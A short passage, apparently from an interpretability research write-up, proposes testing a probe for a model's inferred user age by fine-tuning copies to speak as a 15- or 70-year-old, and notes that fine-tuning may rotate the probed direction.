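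The same idea would work for age, as long as no system message states the age. A researcher could adapt the control that Cywiński and colleagues used for the user's gender by fine-tuning one copy of a model to speak as a 15-year-old and another as a 70-year-old, then running the same neutral conversation through both. If the probe's readings didn't differ, the result would be hard to interpret, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction the probe reads.
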